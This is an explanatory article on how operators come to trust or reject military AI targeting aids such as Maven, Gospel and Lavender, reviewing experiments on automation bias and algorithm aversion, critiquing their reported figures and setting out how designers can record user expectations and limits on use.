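# Operator trust in military AI decision aids, and the requirement that they fail controllably

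## Military decision aids and the people who use them

A military decision aid is software that gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation on a military decision, which the person may accept or reject. The operator is the person who receives the output and acts on it, such as an intelligence analyst, a member of an air-defence crew or an officer who approves strikes. Armed forces use these aids for supply, maintenance and war games as well as for combat, but most of the public argument concerns targeting, where a wrong recommendation can kill people. Armed forces have used them in the large air campaigns over Gaza since 2023 and over Iran in 2026. Developers, buyers and commanders therefore want to know whether operators will rely on an aid no more than it deserves, and whether it will fail controllably. An aid fails controllably when the operator has been warned about that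 kind of failure, can notice it, and can stop it before it does harm.

Researchers usually call these programs decision support systems. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates them to the 1970s, when they relied on intricate decision trees. An older system might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same input would always give the same output (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, 2024). Newer aids learn patterns from data instead. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the work into describing (flagging relevant information), predicting (such as forecasting troop movements) and recommending (nominating a target or a course of action). One aid may do any or all of these.

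Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it identifies, selects and attacks targets with no further human action, so a false identification can lead directly to a death. With a decision aid, Blanchard and Bruun point out, a false output leads to harm only if a person believes it and acts on it. Safety then depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. Yet the same equipment can serve as either. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator engages the target, and an auto-fire mode, in which the system does. A crew that switches from manual to auto-fire turns a decision aid into an autonomous weapon without changing any parts. The label therefore fits a configuration and its rules of use better than it fits a product, which is awkward for international talks that have long concentrated on autonomous weapons.

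### From sensor data to strike

United States forces teach the strike process as six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Suppose a drone films a truck that may carry a rocket launcher.

| Step | What an aid can contribute | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Marks the truck in the video as a possible launcher | An analyst keeps or drops the mark |
| Fix | Compares the video with radar and intercepted signals, and proposes an identity and a position | An analyst confirms what it is and where |
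| Track | Follows the truck and raises an alert when it stops | An operator checks that it is still the same truck |
| Target | Ranks it against other targets, suggests a weapon, estimates harm to civilians | An officer, often with a lawyer's advice, approves or refuses |
| Engage | Drafts and sends the order to the firing unit | A commander gives the order and a crew carries it out |
| Assess | Compares images from before and after, proposes a second strike | An analyst judges the effect |

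An officer gives formal approval at the fourth step, but the aid starts advising at the first, so it has already shaped the options the officer is asked to approve. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an aid that sets priorities influences which potential targets the user sees at all. Officers can hardly ask about a target the aid left off the list, though they can refuse any that it includes.

In practice, staffs do not follow the steps in order. Some targets come from lists that analysts compiled months or years earlier, and old errors in those lists carry through to later steps, as apparently happened before the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The time between approval and effect is also shrinking. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), defines an AI decision aid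 by six functions: taking in data, generating insights for a particular user, letting users build their own displays, sharing a common picture, connecting directly to existing systems, and automating steps that carry out a decision. Its example of automation is software that writes a target assignment in the right format and sends it to the unit concerned. This saves a great deal of typing, but it also removes a pause in which someone might have reconsidered.

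### Maven, Gospel, Lavender and Delta

The Maven Smart System is the best documented of the aids now in service, mainly because American officials often discuss it publicly. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to sort drone video with computer vision, and Palantir now produces the resulting system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, who says the system merges radar, imagery and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes a course of action. Press reports collected by Nadibaidze and colleagues describe a map with yellow boxes around potential targets and blue ones around no-strike zones. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports another Pentagon official's estimate of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by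 September. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Stanley has also said that it replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Officials insist that people make every decision to strike, but none of these statements includes the share of recommendations that people reject.

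Israel's Gospel (in Hebrew, Habsora) recommends mainly buildings and other structures as targets. In a post of 2 November 2023, cited in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023), the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) described using it to produce targets rapidly from the latest intelligence. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, gives the fullest account of how it works. Algorithms search intercepts, satellite images and social media for the coordinates of tunnels, rockets and similar targets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer adds those that pass to a "target bank". The thoroughness of the vetting is disputed. An anonymous source told +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, that superiors judged the staff by the number of targets they generated.

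According to three of Dwoskin's sources, Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phone numbers could raise it. In +972 Magazine's *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Yuval Abraham describes a threshold score above which the army treated someone as a militant. The IDF rejects nearly all of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources.

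Sources disagree most sharply over how long Lavender's reviewers had for each target. Abraham's original article, excerpted in Longreads' *Lavender: the AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza* (2024), relies on one source who spoke of about "20 seconds", long enough to make sure that the person was male. Nadibaidze and colleagues relay reports that intelligence staff checked a sample of the names for two weeks, found about 90 per cent of them correct, and then stopped checking. Dwoskin's sources said that vetting recommendations from Gospel and Lavender took from three minutes to five hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite her article in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) when they call the report of mere seconds "likely incorrect".

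But her article also includes testimony that the army cut the human intelligence required for each Lavender prediction from two pieces to one, that some poorly trained soldiers attacked without any corroboration, and that at times the rules required only a check of the target's sex. The two sets of figures may time different tasks, since an analyst's vetting and an officer's authorisation are separate steps. The IDF replied that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but this does not show whether they did so in practice. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, acknowledges that nobody can fully test the reported claims without access to the systems. Review times probably varied considerably between units and phases of the war, and some were very short.

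Ukraine's Delta is closer to the describing end of the range. The defence ministry created it with NATO partners, and the government approved its introduction into the armed forces in February 2023. It gives commanders live information and maps, which they combine with other intelligence to decide where and how to attack. Little else about it is publicly known. Kahn and colleagues group it with two artillery programs, GIS Arta and Kropyva, as tools that give algorithmic recommendations. Nadibaidze and colleagues, writing in September 2024, could not establish how often Ukrainian forces used Delta or with what results, and they doubted that the artillery programs contained AI.

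### Trust, reliance and two ways of getting them wrong

Lavender's critics and the IDF are, in effect, arguing about how operators used a machine's advice. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with equipment, had terms for this long before Lavender. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished the sensible use of automation from misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it) and abuse (automating a task without regard for the people who must work with the result). In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour, and asked how designers could match both to what a machine can do.

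An analyst might screen drone images with an aid that marks rocket launchers. Her trust is her belief that the aid will help in an uncertain situation, for example by picking out launchers through haze that she can't see through. Her reliance is what she does with its marks. With forty images waiting, she may forward the coordinates without opening the image, even if she thinks poorly of the aid. Her answers to a questionnaire would then show low trust even though a log of her actions would show heavy reliance.

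Calibrated reliance means accepting the aid's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If the aid marks ten objects as launchers and eight of them are, a calibrated analyst forwards those eight and rejects the other two. Accepting advice as often as the aid is correct is not enough. An analyst who forwards eight of the ten at random does that, but she still forwards an average of 1.6 of the two false marks.

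Automation bias is relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues follow earlier psychologists in dividing it into two errors. An analyst makes a commission error if the aid marks an irrigation pipe as a launcher and she forwards the mark, even though the image plainly shows a pipe. She makes an omission error if the aid fails to mark a launcher under netting and she misses it because she no longer searches the whole frame. Omission errors are much harder to find afterwards because the log contains no mark to review.

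The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice because it comes from a machine. An analyst shows it if she deletes the aid's marks whenever her first glance disagrees, even after watching it outperform her section for a month. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The example is a little loose, because a crew that expected an attack could have overridden a human colleague just as quickly.

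### Plausible errors, arriving faster

All of these faults can occur with a rule-based aid, but language models, which generate text, make the commission error easier to commit. Wood and colleagues note that vendors advertise them for writing briefings, reports and narrative explanations. According to Klare, one such model, Anthropic's Claude, was merged with Maven in late 2024. The combination let commanders generate target lists by category and rank the targets by importance. By May 2026 the Pentagon had barred Anthropic from military work and recruited OpenAI and others in its place, so the model can change while the interface stays the same. Kahn and colleagues observe that when present-day AI goes wrong, the result is often a plausible falsehood rather than an obvious breakdown. An old range calculator with a bad input might give a bomber a range of zero, which anybody would notice,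 but a language model that has misread a report can still return a tidy paragraph with a place, a unit and a reason.

Dwoskin reports that Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that an earlier kind of Israeli language software could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. Both readings make sense, so an analyst cannot detect the mistake from the output alone.

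Data fusion, the merging of many sources into one picture, can also hide where a conclusion came from. In the Israeli case, an individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders, who worked from daily reports, did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told Dwoskin. An officer in that position who sees three indications agree on a map cannot know whether they are three pieces of evidence or one piece counted three times.

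Decision aids also increase the pace at which targets must be reviewed. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets in Gaza a year and that the machine generated 100 a day, about 700 times as many. Over Iran, by Stanley's figures, American forces struck 13,000 targets in 38 days with Maven's help, or roughly one every four minutes. If each review took five hours, the upper limit given by Dwoskin's sources, 100 recommendations a day would require 500 hours of analysts' time, or more than sixty eight-hour shifts. At three minutes each, one analyst could review all 100 in five hours.

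The best-known claim about labour saved concerns Maven. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory analysed its use in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in 2024. They found, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat, that in 2022 about 20 people did targeting work that had taken some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure deserves to be taken seriously because the researchers had direct access to the system. Kahn and colleagues, however, report it as a hundredfold cut in the time needed to target accurately, when it is a comparison of staff numbers. It compares two different settings nineteen years apart and doesn't measure how many of the targets were correct. Some of the 2,000 presumably checked the evidence behind targets. If so, part of the labour saved was checking, and the remaining 20 need some other protection against wrong recommendations.

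### Who has to decide what

Responsibility for that protection falls on several people, most of whom never see a live target. Whoever specifies the aid decides its task, the conditions it must work in, which errors are tolerable, and what the operator must be able to see and stop. The tester must choose operators, conditions and deliberate faults that make the trial resemble the real job, and define beforehand what counts as catching a fault. The accepting authority, the official who signs the aid into service, decides whether the trial evidence is good enough, for which tasks, and under what conditions the approval lapses.

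Commanders can quickly undo earlier work on a decision aid by changing how their staff use it. In Gaza, the required corroborating intelligence was reportedly cut from two pieces to one, which changed how people were to use the output without changing the software. A commander sets how many recommendations a shift must clear, the minimum evidence for each, and when staff should work without the aid. The operator has the narrowest choice and makes it most often, which is whether to accept a recommendation, reject it, or hold it until someone has looked at evidence that the aid did not use.

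## How operators come to trust or reject a recommendation

An operator who must accept, reject or hold a recommendation seldom has time to review the aid's record each time. Much of the decision depends on what colleagues say about the aid, how it performed last week, how many items are waiting and what the commander expects. Since 2023, researchers have tested several of these influences on soldiers and officer cadets, with conflicting results. Some fear that operators will approve whatever the aid proposes, while others have found soldiers rejecting a machine's recommendations when they would have accepted the same ones from a colleague.

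### Reputation before first use

Most operators hear about an aid before they see it. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied which descriptions of an aid lead senior American officers to trust it. In October 2023 he ran a conjoint experiment at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Officers read descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology in a large war against a peer adversary and rated their trust in each. The descriptions were invented and their features varied at random, which let him estimate how much each feature affected trust on average. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

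Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise technology and 0.59 for moderately precise technology. It was 0.68 when people shared control with the machine and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The risk of civilian deaths affected trust most, and average trust fell to 0.47 when that risk was highest. Both American and international regulation raised trust. Trust did not differ reliably by whether the technology was used on the ground, in the air or in space, or by whether China or Russia also had it.

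These officers were evidently not in awe of machines. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But they were rating a written description of a technology, which included its precision and its death toll. An operator looking at a recommendation has neither figure for that case. The ratings are best read as a guide to what an aid's reputation depends on, and they don't show what the same officers would do with its output.

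General knowledge of AI also affects trust, but the relationship is not linear. In 2024 Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people who knew least about AI to be the most averse to it, people who knew a little to over-rely on it, and the effect to level off with further knowledge. Kahn and colleagues describe the result as a Dunning-Kruger pattern, in which beginners overrate their understanding. If that holds for soldiers, operators who have just finished a short introductory course may pose the greatest risk.

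### Why operators watch a more reliable aid less

Operators soon begin to judge an aid by their own experience with it rather than by its reputation. In a 2016 review of experiments on automation bias, David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This is easy to understand in light of an analyst's working day, although Kahn and colleagues call it paradoxical.

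Suppose an operator screens forty images a shift and opens every one to check the aid's answer. If the aid is wrong once in ten images, she finds about four errors a shift and can see why checking is useful. If it is wrong once in a thousand, she finds about one error every twenty-five shifts. Each check takes as long as before, but nearly all of them confirm the aid's answer, so she starts to skip some. This is reasonable, since the time she saves may do more good elsewhere. But an aid's errors tend to cluster when the enemy changes its camouflage or a sensor drifts, and by then she is out of practice at checking.

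When an aid becomes modestly more accurate, more of its wrong recommendations may still be accepted if the operator becomes less attentive. The share of recommendations that are wrong but accepted is the aid's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the operator misses. If the aid errs 10 per cent of the time and the operator misses a fifth of its errors, that share is 2 per cent. If the error rate halves to 5 per cent but she misses three-fifths of the errors, it rises to 3 per cent. A larger gain in accuracy can outweigh any loss of attention, since with an error rate of 1 per cent the share cannot exceed 1 per cent even if she stops checking altogether.

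Operators trust a decision aid less after they notice it make an error. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey coined the term "algorithm aversion" in a 2015 paper. They found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to abandon it even when it had outperformed a human forecaster. Lushenko likewise cites research in which high initial trust in AI declined as the system underperformed.

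An operator should trust an aid less after an error, but how much less depends on the aid's record and the cause of the error. If an operator began with no opinion and has seen the aid get twenty cases right, a standard estimate of its accuracy is 21 out of 22, or 95 per cent (the estimate adds one success and one failure to the record). A failure on the next case lowers that to 21 out of 23, or 91 per cent. An operator who stops using the aid after that has overreacted, unless the failure revealed a cause that will recur. If the aid mistook an irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher, the operator has good reason to distrust it over farmland but almost none at sea.

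### Pressure from the clock and from above

Time pressure makes a recommendation harder to check, so operators fall back on the opinion they already hold of the aid. They probably accept more recommendations from an aid they trust, and may ignore one they distrust altogether. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines an aid highlighting a single building on a targeting screen full of structures and heat signatures, while aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 also warned about haste (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

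Official policy can require operators to defer to a machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 catapult launch from an American aircraft carrier. The pilot keeps his or her hands off the control stick during the launch because the flight computer sets the climb-out angle better than even an elite pilot can. The flight manual tells pilots to stay "out of the loop" while monitoring the launch closely. The rule is sound because the task is narrow and the Navy has performed it many times.

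A staff procedure can likewise tell analysts to forward every target above a given score, but without the same track record to justify it. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors caused by such procedures from errors caused by an analyst's automation bias. If a procedure tells staff to rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, whoever wrote the procedure is at fault, and an analyst who follows it is not showing automation bias. Both kinds of error look the same from outside, so an inquiry that finds a string of unexamined approvals needs the unit's orders as well as its logs to determine the cause. If the cause is the procedure, further training for the analyst will not fix the problem.

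Leaders can influence how far their staff trust a decision aid without giving a written order. Lushenko notes that people sometimes trust a machine because they have watched others do so, and that subordinates copy their leaders' habits. A colonel who reads out the aid's list at the morning briefing without questioning it shows the staff that they need not question it either.

### A machine's word when civilians may die

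High stakes could make an operator more likely to accept a recommendation or more likely to reject it. People facing a frightening decision may want to share the blame. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering" in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, where a person defers to a machine partly to escape guilt if the outcome is terrible. But psychologists have repeatedly found that people judge harm from action more severely than equal harm from inaction, which gives an operator a reason to refuse a doubtful strike.

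For *Black Box Warfare*, published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a close replica of a real military targeting aid and ran two experiments on it with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. As they explain in *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, they wanted to know whether people would defer to a machine because it seems objective and efficient, or prefer human analysts because the machine has limits and it is hard to hold anyone to account for it.

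Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from an AI decision aid, especially when the expected harm to civilians was high. More detailed information removed the gap. A reader's notes on the article, posted under Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, describe the added detail as three points of source data. They also list personal traits associated with higher approval, including vengefulness towards the adversary and conservative politics. The abstract and Shereshevsky's own summary give the direction of these effects but not their size, so a commander cannot learn from them whether approval was two percentage points lower with the aid or twenty.

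Shereshevsky adds that the team found no evidence of automation bias. This finding is limited, because comparing how people treat human and AI recommendations does not show whether they catch the aid's errors. Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, of which 80 are sound and 20 rest on a mistake. They approve 70 when the proposals carry a human analyst's name and 60 when they carry the aid's. The 40 they refuse from the aid might include all 20 mistakes, or they might all be sound, with every mistake approved. The gap between sources is ten approvals in both cases. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know which recommendations are wrong and count how many of those the officers refuse.

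The same doubt applies to the remedy. Fuller explanation raised approval of the aid's proposals to the level that human proposals received, and the abstract says it made participants' evaluations more thoughtful. Explanation corrected an aversion if the extra approvals went to sound proposals, but it introduced a new source of error if participants approved well-explained mistakes just as readily. Even the word "aversion" assumes that the proposals were good, since rejecting a bad one is not a fault. The experiments, which involved more than two thousand people who know the work, do establish that soldiers do not defer to a targeting aid merely because it is a machine.

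### Trusting one's own eyes

An operator who disagrees with an aid has to decide which of them is more likely to be right. Suppose he tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones correctly 80 per cent of the time, the aid does so 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The aid will be right and the operator wrong in 19 per cent of cases (0.95 × 0.20), and the reverse will be true in 4 per cent (0.05 × 0.80). The aid is therefore right in 19 of every 23 disagreements, or about 83 per cent, and he should usually accept its answer. If the aid were right only 70 per cent of the time, it would be right in about 37 per cent of disagreements, and he should usually keep his own answer. To work this out, he has to know his own accuracy as well as the aid's, and people are poor judges of their own accuracy.

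*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes simulations that the Australian Army funded in 2024. In them, 81 trainee officers played the gunner of a remote weapon who covers colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In each short film, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or a harmless object. The trainee was to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some films carried text labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

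The first 54 participants saw clear footage. They decided correctly in 78.6 per cent of films with correct labels, 78.2 per cent with no labels and 75.9 per cent with wrong ones. The researchers suspected that the footage was too easy, so they darkened and blurred it for another 27 participants. This group decided correctly in 69.4 per cent of films with correct labels, 66.7 per cent with no labels and, oddly, 72.2 per cent with wrong ones. (The paper assigns these figures to one of its two series of films, but they average to the totals for both.) None of the differences was statistically significant. But the second round had only about 108 decisions in each condition, so a true effect of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected.

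In one series, the harmless object was an oddly shaped camera. In the researchers' model, the chance of a correct decision in clear footage was 94 per cent when a figure in uniform carried a rifle, but 32 per cent when he carried the camera. Most trainees shot the man with the camera, even when he was correctly labelled. The paper describes a tendency to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with this result. Participants stayed overwhelmingly confident even when they were wrong, and they were more confident with blurred footage than with clear footage.

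Dobos and colleagues suggest two reasons why the labels had so little effect. The briefing had warned participants that labels might be wrong, and people tend to prefer the senses they have used all their lives to an unfamiliar device. The warning was accurate. Half of the labels that appeared were wrong, so participants had good reason to ignore them. The result therefore doesn't show how the same trainees would treat a label that is right 95 times in 100.

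### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

The West Point experiment by Kahn and colleagues does measure what happens when the advice is wrong. In May 2025, 236 cadets from a compulsory course at the US Military Academy identified aircraft as friendly or enemy from the wing's taper and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country study, which had used the same design in 2022. They included only members of the public who had attended university and were no older than 25.

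Each participant had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten scored rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five easier scored rounds, the picture showed enough to determine the answer, while in the five harder ones, one of the three features was hidden. Participants answered, received advice, and could then change their answer. The advice was randomly assigned to come from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, to be right or wrong, and to include a note that its source had been extensively tested or was still in testing. On average, participants received no advice in one round in nine.

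The best-known result, from the easier rounds with AI advice, is that cadets switched from their own answer to wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9 per cent) and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0 per cent). Those totals include rounds in which the advice was right, so nobody could have switched to wrong advice. A second analysis kept only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice score, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. In that analysis, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 per cent (15.0 to 21.3), and the two intervals do not overlap.

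Both pairs of figures are correct, but they measure different things. The lower pair gives the share of all advised decisions that ended in this kind of error, so it would change if the aid became more or less accurate. The higher pair gives the chance that a person follows the aid when it is wrong, which is what a commander needs to know about the people on shift. Quoting 3.9 per cent as the chance that a cadet follows a bad recommendation understates that chance by half.

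It is less clear why the cadets did better. They scored 77 per cent in practice, while the public scored 52 per cent, barely above guessing. They also knew more about AI, but neither practice score nor AI background predicted the error after controlling for being at West Point. The two surveys were three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between, and 72 per cent of the cadets were men, compared with 43 per cent of the public. The two groups' scores for trust in AI were almost the same, at 0.61 and 0.59, so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour. Defense One's headline, *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, overstates the result, because the researchers compared two groups and trained neither. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right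 now".

The cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the note described a well-tested source and in 4.6 per cent when it described an untested one, whereas the public hardly distinguished the two. (A summary table in the paper puts overall switching about twice as high, so the ratio between the two rates is more reliable than the rates themselves.) Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. A history of testing is a reason to trust advice outside the laboratory, but in the experiment the note had no connection with whether the advice was right. A vendor could exploit the same reliance on reputation through good marketing.

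### What the aversion figure counts

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. They conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice. Judging by the published counts, however, the rejection figure seems to measure something else.

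The paper says that it counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its totals are about twice as large as that rule should produce. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have had AI advice. Because the advice was equally likely to be right or wrong, it should have contradicted the first answer about half the time, regardless of how accurate the cadets were. That gives about 262 contradictions, but the paper's total is 516. For the public, the same calculation gives 1,560 rounds and 780 contradictions, and the paper's total is 1,592. Both totals are close to the expected number of all easier rounds with AI advice.

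Cadets were counted as following advice only if they switched their answer to match it, so a cadet who had already given the right answer could not be counted as following correct advice. If everyone who did not follow correct advice was counted as rejecting it, the "rejected" count includes cadets who had agreed with it from the start. A cadet who identified every aircraft correctly and never changed an answer would score zero for automation bias and about 50 per cent for aversion, which is close to the published 44 and 45 per cent.

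The rejection rate can be roughly corrected by counting only trials in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. About 258 of the cadets' 516 trials should have included correct advice. The paper counts 229 of these as rejections, which leaves about 29 in which a cadet switched to the right answer. If the cadets' first answers matched their practice score of 77 per cent, about 59 of the 258 trials began with a wrong answer. Cadets then accepted the correction in about 29 trials and rejected it in about 30, so the corrected rejection rate is about half. Those 30 rejections make up about 6 per cent of all trials. If first answers were right 85 per cent of the time, the corrected rate falls to about a quarter. For the public, using their practice score of 52 per cent, it is about four-fifths.

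These estimates are too rough to replace the published ones, but they mean that the experiment does not show that aversion is more common than automation bias, and that the near-identical percentages do not show that cadets and the public resist good advice equally. The finding about wrong advice holds up better, although the same coding affects it. Participants who were wrong from the start, and whose wrong answer the AI confirmed, are counted as having correctly rejected the advice, which makes automation bias look rarer than it was among people who could have shown it. This probably lowers the public's measured rate more than the cadets', because the public made more mistakes of their own, so the cadets' advantage would survive a correction. Kahn and colleagues could settle the matter by republishing the counts for only the answers that the AI contradicted.

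It is also hard to call any of this aversion because the advice, as in the Australian films, was right half the time. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time should keep his own answer when he disagrees with such an aid, because the aid is right in only 23 per cent of those disagreements. Cadets could not know this, since they got no feedback after practice, but their reluctance to change their answers helped them.

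### Which error is the greater danger

Those who think over-reliance is the main danger can argue that aids are becoming more accurate, that accuracy makes operators less vigilant, and that the remaining errors are plausible ones. Kahn argues that having a person oversee a machine gives a false sense of security unless training, testing and procedure support that person's judgement. An officer can often reconsider after wrongly refusing a strike, but not after wrongly approving one. Experiments may also understate the problem, because people take more care when they know a researcher is watching, and because the West Point design could not detect omission errors. No laboratory has reproduced the conditions described in the disputed reports of very short Lavender reviews, in which tired people handled case after case during a long war.

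Shereshevsky observes that legal and ethical writers often assume human approval will become a formality, and that repetition risks turning this assumption into conventional wisdom. When he and his colleagues examined the question, they found the reverse. Rejecting good advice can also kill people, as the example of the man with the camera shows and as may actually have happened aboard the *Vincennes*. A force that warns its operators only about automation bias may teach them to disregard a label that would have prevented a death.

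Much of the disagreement comes from comparing unlike things.

| Who took part | What they judged | How they could check it | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Point cadets and young adults | Aircraft, in ten or seven seconds | Against a picture guide | Switching to the advice |
| Israeli military personnel | Proposed strikes | Through the intelligence supplied | Approval of the strike |
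| Australian trainee officers | A stranger in a short film | By eye | Correct decisions to shoot or hold fire |
| Officers at American war colleges | Written descriptions of a technology | Not at all | Stated trust |

The task probably explains much of this difference. Cadets and trainees could look at the aircraft or the stranger for themselves, and they mostly believed what they saw. Nobody can tell that a score compiled from phone records and group memberships is wrong just by looking at it. The West Point participants also had to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, which gave them a position to defend. An analyst working through an aid's list sees the recommendation first.

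Stakes and time differ just as much. The Israeli participants were most reluctant when many civilians might die, and such cases invite a second look, unlike a routine strike on an empty building at the end of a shift. None of the participants worked with an aid long enough to learn that it was nearly always right, so all of these studies lacked the condition most likely to cause over-reliance.

When an AI system proposes many targets, operators can reject a large share of them and still approve many mistaken strikes. Shereshevsky compares a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or about 18,000 a year. Officers who rejected half of the system's proposals would seem averse to using it, yet they would still approve about 9,000. If they had missed an error in one of every 50 approvals, about 180 strikes a year would be mistaken, compared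 with at most 100 under the human-led process even if every target it found were wrong.

On this evidence, over-reliance is the greater danger when an aid is established and usually right, its output arrives in bulk, and the operator cannot check its reasoning by looking. Wrongly rejecting its recommendations is the more likely error when the aid is new or unexplained, when the stakes are high, or when operators are confident in what they see for themselves. The same analyst may make both errors within a year. She might delete correct marks in her first week because a colleague called the aid a toy, forward every mark by the sixth month because the aid has rarely been wrong, and go back to deleting correct ones after it performs badly over farmland one morning.

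## Setting down what users expect and where the aid may be used

Operators form expectations of an aid whether or not anyone asks about them. A designer who asks early enough can compare each expectation with what the aid can do and settle any difference in writing. Sometimes the designer can make the expectation a requirement and change the aid to meet it. If that is impossible, a limit on use can rule out the situations in which the expectation would mislead someone. If the aid is adequate but the user misunderstands it, someone has to correct the misunderstanding.

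### Whom to ask, and what

The designer should interview everyone who will act on the output, including the analysts at the screen, the officer who approves strikes, the staff who see only a daily summary and whoever will write the unit's procedures. Their expectations often differ. Developers should answer the same questions separately. If they expect one alert in four to be right and the analysts expect nine in ten, both sides should find out before delivery.

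Guillaume Gadek, in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, describes a supplier that recruits former operators because secrecy keeps it away from users during operations. Former operators know the job as it was when they left, so a few people from the receiving unit should still check their answers.

In interviews, people also tend to describe the official version of their job, so the designer should sit with a shift and watch real decisions, including a routine approval, a rejection, a case held for more evidence, and a decision late on a busy day. The notes should cover what the person looked at, how long the decision took and what would have changed the outcome. They will show which existing checks the aid might displace.

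Four questions cover most of what the designer needs to know. The answers below come from an imaginary analyst who is about to receive an aid that marks rocket launchers in drone video.

| Question | The analyst's answer | What the designer knows | What goes on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will the aid do? | "Find the launchers in my sector." | Developers tested it only in daylight over open ground | Limit: no use at night or over towns, where the section keeps its own search |
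| How often will it be wrong, and when? | "One alert in ten, more or less at random." | Most alerts are wrong where launchers are rare, and farm machinery causes many of them | Correction: brief analysts with expected counts and pictures of typical false alerts |
| What does it do when unsure? | "It tells me." | It shows nothing at all below its alert threshold | Requirement: show doubtful cases, and mark them as doubtful |
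| What will you do then? | "Ask the drone for a second pass." | A second pass takes forty minutes, and alerts disappear after ten | Requirement: keep a held alert open until the new video arrives |

The last question matters because a plan for handling doubt often depends on a drone, a colleague or a spare half-hour that the unit doesn't have. It is easy to leave out because it seems to concern the user rather than the aid.

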